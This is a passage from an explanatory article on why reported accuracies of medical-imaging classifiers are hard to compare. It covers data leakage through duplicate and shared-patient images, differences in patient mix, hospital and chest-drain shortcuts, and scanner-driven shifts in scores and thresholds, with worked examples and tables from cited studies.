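| Sourav and colleagues | 9 | 4,370 photographs left after cleaning, split, then augmented | 0.913 |
| Şevik and Mutlu | 9 | 1,841 hand-picked photographs, split, then augmented | 0.861 |
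| Rieck and colleagues | 10 | 16,242 images, probably the augmented ones, in five-fold cross-validation | 0.773 |

Cheng's team had four images for every photograph. If a random 80% of the images went to training, more than 99% of the test images would have had another version of the same photograph in the training set. Sabiri's team tested on 1,624 images, a tenth of 16,242, so its test set probably contained augmented copies too.

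Rieck's team probably also split a pool of augmented images, but its accuracy is the lowest in the table. The team used small images, 150 pixels across, and a fairly old network design. Sourav's team argues that accuracy varies with the protocol at least as much as with the model. That is plausible, but nobody has run one model under all five protocols, so we don't know how much of the 0.188 range comes from leakage. None of the five studies could split by patient, because the collection has no patient identifiers.

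Sourav's team also searched the collection for exact duplicates and found 464 groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis. These groups contain 942 images, or 17.7% of the collection. In 167 of the groups, the same photograph was filed as both glaucoma and healthy. A classifier that gives identical photographs the same answer must get at least one image in every group wrong. It therefore makes at least 464 errors over the whole collection, so its accuracy cannot exceed 4,854/5,318 = 0.913. (Sourav's own score is also 0.913, but the match is a coincidence, since that score comes from the cleaned images.) Cheng's 0.961 is hard to reconcile with this limit, unless Cheng's team had removed some of the conflicting photographs or the copies differ outside the cropped area that Sourav's team compared.

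The team removed all 942 images because it could not tell which labels were right. This was reasonable, but it probably made the test easier, because most of the conflicts involved glaucoma, healthy eyes and myopia, which are the hardest classes for the classifiers to tell apart. Şevik and Mutlu also removed repeated and mislabelled photographs, but they did so by hand and gave no counts. So the two studies that split their images before augmenting them still tested on different selections of photographs.

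Sourav's team then ran its finished system on REFUGE, a set of 800 labelled photographs taken with other cameras, 80 of which show glaucoma. On the Faridpur test images of healthy eyes and eyes with glaucoma, the system had a sensitivity of 0.933 and a specificity of 0.927. On REFUGE, its sensitivity was 0.950 but its specificity was 0.411. It labelled about 424 of the 720 normal eyes as glaucoma. With its Faridpur specificity, it would have mislabelled about 53. Both the cameras and the patients differed between the two sets, so the drop does not prove that leakage had inflated the Faridpur score.

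Accuracy on the Faridpur test images also poorly predicted which system would do better on other datasets. When the team added a network pretrained on retinal photographs to its three-network ensemble, accuracy on the Faridpur images rose to 0.915, the highest of any version, but balanced accuracy on REFUGE fell from 0.606 to 0.577.

### Copies, shared patients and file headers in brain scans

Near-copies are harder to find than exact duplicates. Vangala, who led the study of children's X-rays, also led an audit of three public collections of brain MRI scans, on which papers routinely report accuracies above 98%. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, shrank each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels and correlated every test image with every training image. They counted two images as copies if their correlation was 0.98 or more. In the most widely used collection,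 named Nickparvar after its compiler, 460 of the 1,600 official test images (28.8%) had a copy in the official training set. Raising the cut-off to 0.995 still left 432, so the result depends little on the cut-off.

The same method found no copies in the children's chest X-rays, which served as a control. A standard duplicate detector flagged 93% of the test images in that set as copies because it could not tell one chest X-ray from another. A paper that reports a duplicate search should therefore name the method and show that it does not flag everything.

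The Nickparvar dataset doesn't include patient identifiers, but one of its source collections does. That collection has 3,064 slices from only 233 patients. The team could trace 201 of the 1,600 test images to it, and 192 of those (95.5%) came from patients who also had images in the training set. The patients behind the other 1,399 test images are unknown.

Datasets with different names can also overlap. About 83% of SARTAJ, another of the three brain collections, is also in Nickparvar, because Nickparvar's compiler used it as a source. Removing the overlap left only 559 of SARTAJ's 3,264 images. If a team trains on Nickparvar and presents SARTAJ as an external test, most of the test images are also in Nickparvar, and many of them were used for training.

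Chest X-ray collections have the same problem. The RSNA pneumonia dataset consists of ChestX-ray14 images with new annotations. Statheros and colleagues found that if they split it in the ordinary way, 72.6% of the test images would match images or patients in their own training and validation data. They tested only on RSNA images from the official ChestX-ray14 test set. This still left overlap in comparisons involving RAD-DINO, a network whose pretraining had included all of those test images. A reader should therefore check the pretraining data as well as the final training set.

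The way a dataset was assembled can also create a shortcut. In Nickparvar, the scans without tumours come from a different source than the scans with tumours. Vangala's team tried to predict the diagnosis from file properties alone, as in the study of children's X-rays, and separated tumour from no tumour on the official test set with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. On the same task, the networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 scored 0.965 and 0.967, and the best of the nine networks scored 0.989.

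The networks cannot read file properties, but images from different sources can also differ in sharpness, brightness or framing, which a network can detect. A score of 0.97 on this test could therefore come from a network that recognises tumours or from one that mainly recognises the source. The check takes minutes on an ordinary computer. It should include the test set, because file properties predicted the labels of the children's X-rays within the training pool but not in the official test set.

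### Why removing the copies changed so little

When Vangala's team removed the 460 copies from the test set, balanced accuracy rose by an average of 0.009 across the nine networks, though the team had expected the scores to fall. For the networks that scored above 0.9, it changed by at most about 0.003.

This seems to contradict an earlier experiment on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image tissue in very fine slices. Neighbouring slices look almost the same, including their noise. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) compared ways of splitting three public datasets, two of the retina and one of breast tissue. According to Sourav and colleagues, splitting by image instead of by volume or subject inflated accuracy by 5% to 30%. It also raised the Matthews correlation coefficient,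 a measure on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification 1, by 0.07 to 0.43.

The two studies measured different things. Tampu's team trained classifiers under each kind of split, so it compared training with leakage to training without it. Vangala's team trained its networks once, with the leakage in place, and then dropped some of the test images. If q is the share of copies in the test set, the change in accuracy from including them is

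accuracy on all images − accuracy on the rest = q × (accuracy on the copies − accuracy on the rest)

With q = 0.2875 and a difference of −0.009, the average network was about 3 percentage points less accurate on the copies than on the rest. (This is approximate because the team reported balanced accuracy.) Leakage may still have raised accuracy on the copies, since they may be harder to classify and leakage may have offset only part of that difficulty. The other test images may also have benefited, since many of them probably share patients with the training set, and they come from the same sources.

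Vangala's team considers three explanations: that the copies are no easier than the other images, that training was too short and varied for the networks to memorise individual scans, and that the shortcuts made memorising unnecessary. To compare the difficulty of the two groups, the team tested two models that had not trained on any of these collections, one biomedical and one general-purpose. The biomedical model was 3.5 points more accurate on the copies than on the other images, but the general-purpose model was 10.1 points less accurate, so the test did not establish which group was harder. The team still concludes that memorisation does not drive the scores, partly because the networks relied on areas outside the brain to about the same extent in both groups. That similarity is suggestive, but the unchanged scores are weak evidence because the difficulty of the copies is unknown.

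*Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, another study of brain-tumour MRI, made the more direct comparison by training the same models on the same images under a split with leakage and a controlled split. With most of the network frozen, accuracy was 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points lower under the controlled split. It fell by 3.9 to 9.6 points on images that had a copy in the training set under the split with leakage, and by 2.3 to 6.9 points on images that shared only a patient with that set. On 750 images with no known link to the training set, accuracy changed by only 0.4 points on average.

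In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers estimated the inflation at less than half a point. They had compared leaked with clean test images, as Vangala's team did. They now call that estimate wrong because the two sets of images also came from different sources. Their search for duplicates had also been incomplete.

The leakage helped some models more than others. A network with a quantum layer lost 5.2 points under the controlled split, while the ordinary network built as its comparison lost only 0.2. Leakage had made the quantum layer look better than it was, so comparing two models may be unfair even when both are tested on the same leaky split.

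There is also no standard amount to subtract from a leaky score. The inflation was 3 to 8 points in this study and 28 points in the Alzheimer's experiment, and Tampu and colleagues cite a gain of up to 41% in work on pathology slides. The inflation depends on how similar a patient's images are, how easily the network memorises them and how hard the task is without the leak. If the data are public, a reader with the means can retrain the model on a clean split. Otherwise, it is safer to leave the result out of the ranking.

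### Repeated tuning on a public test set

Even a clean test set becomes less reliable if developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 0.91, on 656 test images, the size of Sourav's test set. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.91 × 0.09/656) = 0.011. If the versions made their errors independently, the best of the 20 would score about 0.93 on average. Real versions of one classifier share many errors, so this gain over the true accuracy would be smaller. It would be negligible with 50,000 test images, but few medical test sets are that large.

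The same thing can happen across a whole field when teams publish only the versions that beat the previous record. It is hard to measure, because a fresh test set usually differs from the old one in other ways too. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two popular collections of everyday photographs, and found that accuracy fell for all the models they tested. Vangala and colleagues read this as a sign that developers had tuned their models to the old test images. Recht's team thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder, and found that the models ranked in roughly the same order as before.

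A team can guard against this by fixing its plan before it looks at the test set. Sourav and colleagues had already scored their models on two outside datasets during development, and they describe those results as exploratory. For REFUGE, they wrote down the comparison, the metric and the criterion for success, and locked the file on October 26, 2026, before running any model on the images. They compared their ensemble with and without an added network that examines the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Adding the network raised balanced accuracy from 0.606 to 0.681, which met the criterion.

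Most papers on public datasets have no such plan, but they can still disclose how they used the test images. Statheros and colleagues report that they chose some of their model's settings using 442 images from the official ChestX-ray14 test set. Those images are 1.7% of the 25,595 they used to calculate the model's AUC, too few to change the result much.

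## Compare the patients in the two test sets

Two test sets can both be free of leakage and still differ in how hard their patients are to diagnose. Suppose a classifier detects 98% of advanced cases of a disease and 70% of early cases. If 80% of the diseased patients in a test set have advanced disease, its sensitivity is

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.924

If only 30% have advanced disease, its sensitivity is

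0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.784

A classifier can have different sensitivity and specificity in two test sets even when the threshold and prevalence are the same. Sensitivity is an average over the kinds of diseased patients in the test set, and specificity is an average over the kinds of disease-free patients, so both can change with the mix of patients. Researchers call this the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias. Switching to balanced accuracy or AUC doesn't help, because both depend on the same mix.

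Differences in patient mix have a large effect on accuracy only if performance varies a lot between kinds of patients. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues re-examined a hip-fracture classifier with a sensitivity of 0.981. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and displacement. Only 38 (6%) were subtle, and sensitivity for those was 0.900, compared with about 0.99 for the rest. If half the fractures had been subtle, overall sensitivity would have been about 0.94, a drop of about 4 points, which can easily change a ranking.

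### Healthy volunteers and patients with similar diseases

A pneumonia classifier might have a specificity of 0.98 on healthy people and 0.80 on people with heart failure. If everyone without pneumonia in the test set were healthy, its specificity would be 0.98. If half of the people without pneumonia had heart failure and the rest were healthy, it would be 0.89.

This problem is common in case-control studies, in which researchers recruit diseased and disease-free people separately. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, write that such studies tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which case-control designs overestimated performance threefold. The measure behind that figure is the diagnostic odds ratio:

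diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 9 = 36. Tripling it to 108 could mean a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.94. A threefold increase in the ratio therefore sounds larger than the change in either rate, but many published rankings depend on even smaller differences. A later review of 487 studies, *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found the highest estimates in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. Their ratio was 4.9 times as high, but the confidence interval was 0.6 to 37.3, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

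Studies with healthy controls do not always report the higher accuracy one would expect. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled studies of classifiers that detect dying bone in the hip. Eight studies with healthy controls had a pooled sensitivity of 0.89 and specificity of 0.93. Four studies whose controls had other diseases had higher values, 0.95 and 0.96. But the choice of controls cannot affect sensitivity when the classifier and threshold are fixed, so the two groups of studies must differ in other ways, such as their classifiers or their diseased patients. Those differences may be hiding the effect of the controls.

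### Unclear images and hand-picked cases

Researchers can also make a test easier by leaving out difficult patients. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies in which clinicians used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the legs. A study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn reported a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not enroll patients this way reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of 91.8% to 100%. These studies may have excluded complex cases or ambiguous results, although the clinicians' skill may also have differed.

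Suppose a test set has 100 diseased patients, 10 of whom have images too blurred to read, and the classifier detects 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 0.90 if the blurred images are left out and 0.81 if they count as misses. The "intention to diagnose" rule counts an unclear result as an error whether or not the patient has the disease. Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries in which this rule gave an AUC of 0.93, while other ways of handling unclear results gave 0.96 to 0.99. If both papers report how many diseased and disease-free cases they left out, the reader can apply the same rule to both.

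Some teams choose similar numbers of mild and severe cases so that every grade has enough cases to measure. This helps readers compare results grade by grade, but the overall score then describes a mix of patients that no clinic sees. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* balanced its test set this way and warns that its sensitivity and specificity do not directly estimate performance in routine use.

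Selection can also skew a test set in two directions at once. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for testing a prostate biopsy system, describes two groups of patients in which half died of their cancer, far more than in ordinary practice. Yet most patients in one of these groups had lower-grade tumours. A reader who knew only the death rate might expect advanced disease that was easy to recognise. According to the protocol, this mix of patients may prevent fair comparison with other studies.

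### Chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung

Test sets often include patients who have already been treated, for example with the chest drains mentioned earlier, which are easy to see on X-rays of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). When a radiologist on Oakden-Rayner's team reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14, many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. Detection matters most in patients without drains, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

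If these three AUCs were all calculated with the same disease-free X-rays, the overall AUC would be 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.906. The reported overall AUC is slightly different, so the disease-free images may have differed between the groups.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. They trained a network on 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, and repeated the training three times with different samples. Each test set had 300 pneumothorax images and 300 images with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, and the sets differed only in the share of pneumothorax images with drains.

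| Pneumothorax images with a drain | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |

The choice of test patients affected AUC more than a sixfold difference in training data. Networks trained on 4,000 images had an AUC of 0.802 on the CheXpert test set in which every pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 0.767 for the 24,000-image network on patients without drains. If separate papers reported these figures, a reader comparing them would rank the weaker network first.

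Drained pneumothoraces might also be easier to detect for other reasons, such as their size. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested the shortcut more directly by including disease-free X-rays with drains. They built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of the others did not. They tested a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert images in which only the pneumothorax patients had drains, and on images in which only the disease-free patients did. Its AUC was 0.995 on the first set and 0.226 on the second. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the network usually gave a higher score to a disease-free patient with a drain than to a pneumothorax patient without one.

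Newer networks pretrained on large image collections were less affected, but with their pretrained weights frozen, AUC still fell from 0.893 to 0.568 for MedSigLIP and from 0.898 to 0.642 for MedImageInsight. The team built the link between drains and disease into the training data and had only 100 test images per dataset, so these figures show how badly the shortcut can mislead a network but don't measure its usual effect.

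Some classifiers may avoid the problem. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports comparable performance with and without drains. But only 39 of its 195 pneumothorax cases had no drain. If sensitivity in those 39 were 0.80, its confidence interval would extend about 0.13 either way, so the study could have missed a sizeable gap in performance.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

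A network can also use the hospital as a shortcut when one hospital's patients are more likely to have the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients.

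The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, keeping each patient's images together.

| Training images | AUC on NIH | AUC on Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's X-rays were tested separately. In about three-quarters of the combined set's pairs, the pneumonia X-ray came from Mount Sinai and the disease-free one from the NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When a paper pools several hospitals into one test set, the reader should look for the AUC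 within each hospital.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. The overall prevalence of pneumonia was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
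| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The networks' ranking at Indiana is the reverse of their ranking at the training hospitals, though the exact order at Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. Even so, all four networks trained on unequal prevalences did significantly worse at Indiana than at the training hospitals, and the network trained on equal prevalences did not.

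Testing within one hospital doesn't fully remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common in portable scans from inpatient wards (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%), and a network could identify which of the two departments a scan came from without error. The departments used different makes of scanner, among other differences.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extended the tests across hospitals to other networks. It trained seven network designs on each of four public datasets, and their performance fell significantly on the other datasets.

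### Patient tables and subgroup results

A table of patient characteristics is the easiest way to compare two test sets. It should cover age, sex, severity, other diseases, treatment and where the patients received care. Diseased and disease-free patients should have separate columns, because two test sets can have the same average age even if the diseased patients are much older in one of them.

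For a numeric trait such as age, readers can divide the difference between the means by the standard deviation to get a standardised difference, which is comparable across traits. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, used this to check whether the X-rays they had selected resembled the full dataset. The patients in their test set were younger by about 0.25 standard deviations. In Zech's study, the mean age was 63.2 for Mount Sinai's patients and 46.9 for the NIH's, a difference of about one standard deviation. Shahid and Iqbal could not compare hospitals, scanner makers or ethnicity because that information was missing or uninformative, a common limit of tables that compare patients.

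The table shows that the patients differ, but the reader needs separate results for each kind of patient to see whether the differences affect the classifier. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for detecting pancreatic tumours on six groups of CT scans. In one US group, a model called nnU-Net had a sensitivity of 52% in patients aged 21 to 40 and 86% in those over 80. Rankings also changed between groups of scans. VSmTrans was the strongest model in that US group but among the weakest in a Californian one, although differences in how the hospitals took the scans may have contributed.

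Subgroup results can mislead when the groups are tiny. In another group of scans, Chen and colleagues report that MedNeXt, the best model overall, had a sensitivity of zero in Black and Pacific Islander patients, and they call the racial disparities "severe and systemic". But the percentages in their table are consistent with only two tumours among the Black patients and one among the Pacific Islanders. Three missed tumours are weak evidence of a systemic disparity. In the US group with the age results, the same model detected a larger share of tumours in Black patients (55%) than in White patients (43%). A subgroup table should therefore give the numbers of diseased and disease-free cases in every row.

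### Reweighting to a common case mix

If both studies report results by severity, a reader can estimate how the two classifiers would compare on the same mix of patients. Suppose the two invented pneumonia studies give these results:

| Pneumonias found | Study A (invented) | Study B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive | 14 of 15 (0.933) | 117 of 120 (0.975) |
| Mild | 16 of 35 (0.457) | 27 of 40 (0.675) |
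| All | 30 of 50 (0.600) | 144 of 160 (0.900) |

In study B, 75% of the pneumonias were extensive, against 30% in study A. With study B's mix, classifier A would have a sensitivity of

0.75 × 0.933 + 0.25 × 0.457 = 0.814

This reduces B's lead from 0.300 to 0.086. Study A had only 15 extensive pneumonias, so chance could explain the remaining difference. With study A's mix instead, classifier B's sensitivity would be 0.765 and its lead would be 0.165. The lead depends on the mix because B's advantage is larger for mild pneumonia, so a hospital should use the mix it expects among its own patients. The same method works for specificity, with patients without pneumonia grouped by their other conditions.

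If results for individual patients are available, the reader can give each case a weight:

weight = share of this kind of case in the target mix / its share in the study

To match study B's mix of mild and extensive cases, each extensive pneumonia in study A would get a weight of 0.75/0.30 = 2.5, and each mild one would get 0.25/0.70 = 0.36.

Researchers can also equalise the mix when they choose the images. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) did this to investigate why pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women. The difference in AUC was significant with the natural distribution of drains in CheXpert (p < 0.001), but not when the team balanced the images by drain (p > 0.1). The team concluded that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the difference. This is plausible, but a non-significant result does not prove that no difference remained.

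### When reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot supply results for patients a study never tested. If 25% of study B's pneumonias were in children and study A had no children, the formula for the weight would divide by zero. If classifier A detected 80% of pneumonias in adults, its sensitivity on study B's mix could be anywhere from 60% (0.75 × 80%), if it missed every pneumonia in children, to 85%, if it detected them all. The reader can compare the two classifiers on adults but lacks the data to compare them on children.

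The same problem arises when nearly all patients in one group come from one hospital. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, all 552 Hispanic or Latino patients in the chest X-ray test data came from a single hospital's dataset, as did 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients. No weighting could separate the effect of being Hispanic or Latino from the effect of that hospital, so the researchers compared racial groups within each hospital.

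Reweighting also fails if a study did not record the trait that matters. Two pneumothorax test sets could match on age, sex and severity while one contained only patients with drains and the other only patients without. In the CheXpert experiment, that difference alone changed AUC from 0.767 to 0.847, and reweighting by age, sex and severity would not correct for it.

Researchers can sometimes recover a missing trait from the images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) trained a separate network to detect chest drains, because ChestX-ray14 does not label them. The network found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The team used it to label images from other hospitals, but the paper warns that some of these labels may be wrong because nobody checked them by hand.

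Even correctly calculated reweighting may not explain the original gap. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) reweighted one set of brain MRI scans to show that the share of slices with a tumour strongly affects how often a model's "yes" is wrong. The paper notes that this does not prove case mix alone explains the difference between that set and another, because the scanners and image processing also differed.

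### Training a classifier to tell the test sets apart

A reader with the images from both studies can train a classifier to predict which test set each image came from, then check it on held-out images. An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier found little difference between the sets, although a small or poorly trained classifier can miss a difference. In the children's X-ray study described earlier, Vangala's team got an AUC of 0.697 when it compared the official test images with the training pool.

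A high AUC does not prove that the patients differ. Zech's team trained a network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, which are unrelated to the patient's health.

Training the classifier on recorded traits such as age, sex and severity avoids this problem, though it can only detect differences in those traits. Its output can also provide the weights. If it gives a patient in study A a probability p of belonging to study B, weighting that patient by p/(1 − p) makes study A's patients resemble study B's. This should be done separately for diseased and disease-free patients. If the classifier separates the two studies almost perfectly, a few patients will get very large weights and determine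 the result, a sign that the studies have too few similar patients for reweighting to work.

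## Compare the scanners and the way images were taken

Two hospitals could test a classifier on very similar patients and still get different results because their scanners produce different images. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this acquisition shift, a change that comes from the scanner or the imaging protocol. It can distort a ranking if only one study tests its classifier on the same make of scanner that produced the training images.

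### How machines change an image

Detectors differ in resolution. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) gives a pixel size of 70 micrometres for Hologic and Siemens mammography machines and 100 for GE machines. A speck of calcium 0.5 mm across, which can be an early sign of breast cancer, therefore spans about seven pixels on a Hologic or Siemens machine and five on a GE machine.

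Detectors also differ in how they turn X-rays into pixel values. Doubling the X-rays doubles the pixel value if the response is linear, but adds a fixed amount if it is logarithmic. A network that has learned how bright or grainy a tumour looks on one detector may score the same tumour differently on another.

The machine's software then sharpens edges, reduces noise and adjusts contrast to suit human readers. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers the settings of 498 UK mammography machines. There were seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. Five clinics had Fujifilm machines, and no two of them processed images the same way. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard X-ray dose. Raising the dose from 100% to 150% would cut noise relative to the signal by about 18%, if all the noise came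 from the random arrival of X-rays.

A paper that describes its images only as "Siemens mammograms" therefore leaves out much of what a reader needs. The model, software version, processing setting and dose are usually in the header of each image file. The audit did not include running a classifier on any images, so it shows how much the settings vary but not how much that variation affects accuracy.

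A CT scanner calculates its slices from X-ray measurements at many angles, and the operator can choose a sharp but grainy reconstruction or a smooth one. Pathology laboratories differ in how strongly they stain tissue, and retinal cameras differ in colour and field of view. File compression can remove fine detail and leave faint square blocks.

### Shifted scores and lost ranking

A change of scanner can move all of a classifier's scores up or down without changing their order. The AUC then stays the same, but a fixed threshold gives a different sensitivity and specificity. A change of scanner can also make diseased and disease-free images harder to tell apart, which lowers the AUC. Suppose that ten patients, five of them with the disease, have images taken on three scanners, and that the threshold is 0.5:

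| | Scores of diseased patients | Scores of disease-free patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Scanner 2 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Scanner 3 | 0.80, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

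Every score on scanner 2 is 0.20 lower than on scanner 1, so the classifier misses three of the five diseased patients instead of one. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 restores the original sensitivity and specificity. On scanner 3, the order of the scores is different, and no threshold gives both a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80. If a paper reported only the AUC, readers would miss the problem with scanner 2. If it reported only accuracy, they would see a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 on scanner 2 and to 0.60 on scanner 3, but not that a new threshold would fix the drop on scanner 2.

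Shifts like the one on scanner 2 also occur in practice. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer and set its threshold on Hologic images, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. On three other makes of machine, the AUC held up, but the threshold no longer kept sensitivity and specificity equal. The reported results correspond to a balanced accuracy of only 0.648 on images from IMS Giotto machines in Hungary, but 0.800 on Siemens images and 0.822 on GE images. A change in the balance between sensitivity and specificity may not show up in balanced accuracy, because values of 0.80 and 0.80 have the same mean as 0.95 and 0.65.

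In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. They used 22,673 mammograms taken on three devices in a Swiss screening programme. They first used a threshold of 23 for all three devices, then chose a separate threshold for each.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
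| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Share flagged at 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at 23 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.657 |
| Specificity at 23 | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.954 |
| Device's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at own threshold | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.771 |
| Specificity at own threshold | 0.876 | 0.831 | 0.920 |

Even after adjustment for age, breast density and other traits, the mean score was clearly lower on Philips images than on the others, by about 10 points. The product may also be worse at ranking Philips images, but this is less certain. Blum and colleagues call its performance on them poor even with a separate threshold, and it flagged 27 of the 35 cancers, while the radiologists had found 33. But its balanced accuracy was 0.846 on Philips, 0.877 on Siemens and 0.868 on GE, and the confidence interval for Philips is wide (0.756 to 0.911) because there were so few cancers.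 The team also chose the separate thresholds on the same mammograms it used to test them, so those results are probably somewhat too high.

Hickman and colleagues studied a different task, picking out the quarter of women with the densest breasts, and found that networks ranked women clearly less accurately on images from makes of scanner they had not been trained on. A network trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens and 0.56 on GE, which is close to guessing. One trained on GE images had an AUC of 0.97 on GE, and 0.63 and 0.68 on the other two makes. Chance differences in training cannot explain drops this large, because five more networks trained on separate sets of Hologic images all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic. Each make's images came from different women, and those with Siemens images were older and had denser breasts. The team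 could not tell whether the detectors or the processing software caused the drops.

### Four risk algorithms on two mammography systems

Products trained on images from many machines may be more robust. In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran four algorithms on 112,621 mammograms from the UK screening programme: the academic model Mirai and one each from iCAD, ScreenPoint Medical and Google. Radiologists had found no cancer on these mammograms. The algorithms had to predict which women would be diagnosed in the next five years, as 1,225 were. This is harder than detecting a cancer that is already visible, so the AUCs below are not comparable with those of detection systems.

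Under an agreement with the companies, the paper calls the algorithms DL-1 to DL-4 without revealing which is which.

| Algorithm | AUC on all mammograms | AUC on Philips | AUC on GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL-1 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DL-2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| DL-3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 or 0.69 |
| DL-4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Only DL-3's performance differed significantly between the two systems. The paper reports its AUC on GE as both 0.68 and 0.69. With either value, if one study had tested DL-3 on GE images and another had tested DL-2 on Philips images, a reader comparing the studies would see the two algorithms as about equal, even though DL-2 was significantly better on both systems.

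All the Philips mammograms came from one screening site, in Cambridge and Huntingdon, and all the GE mammograms came from another, in Norfolk and Norwich. The study therefore cannot prove that the scanner, rather than another difference between the sites, caused DL-3's drop. Still, if the Philips site's patients had been harder to assess, the other three algorithms would probably have done noticeably worse there too. It seems more likely that DL-3 performs poorly on Philips images, although it could also be more sensitive than the others to some difference between the patients.

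The other three algorithms had similar AUCs on both systems, but that does not show that one threshold would work on both. To measure how many cancers each algorithm would catch, Rothwell and colleagues flagged a set share of scores, such as the top 4%, instead of applying a fixed threshold. A clinic that uses a fixed threshold needs to know what share it flags on each system.

### A glaucoma model on 13 outside datasets

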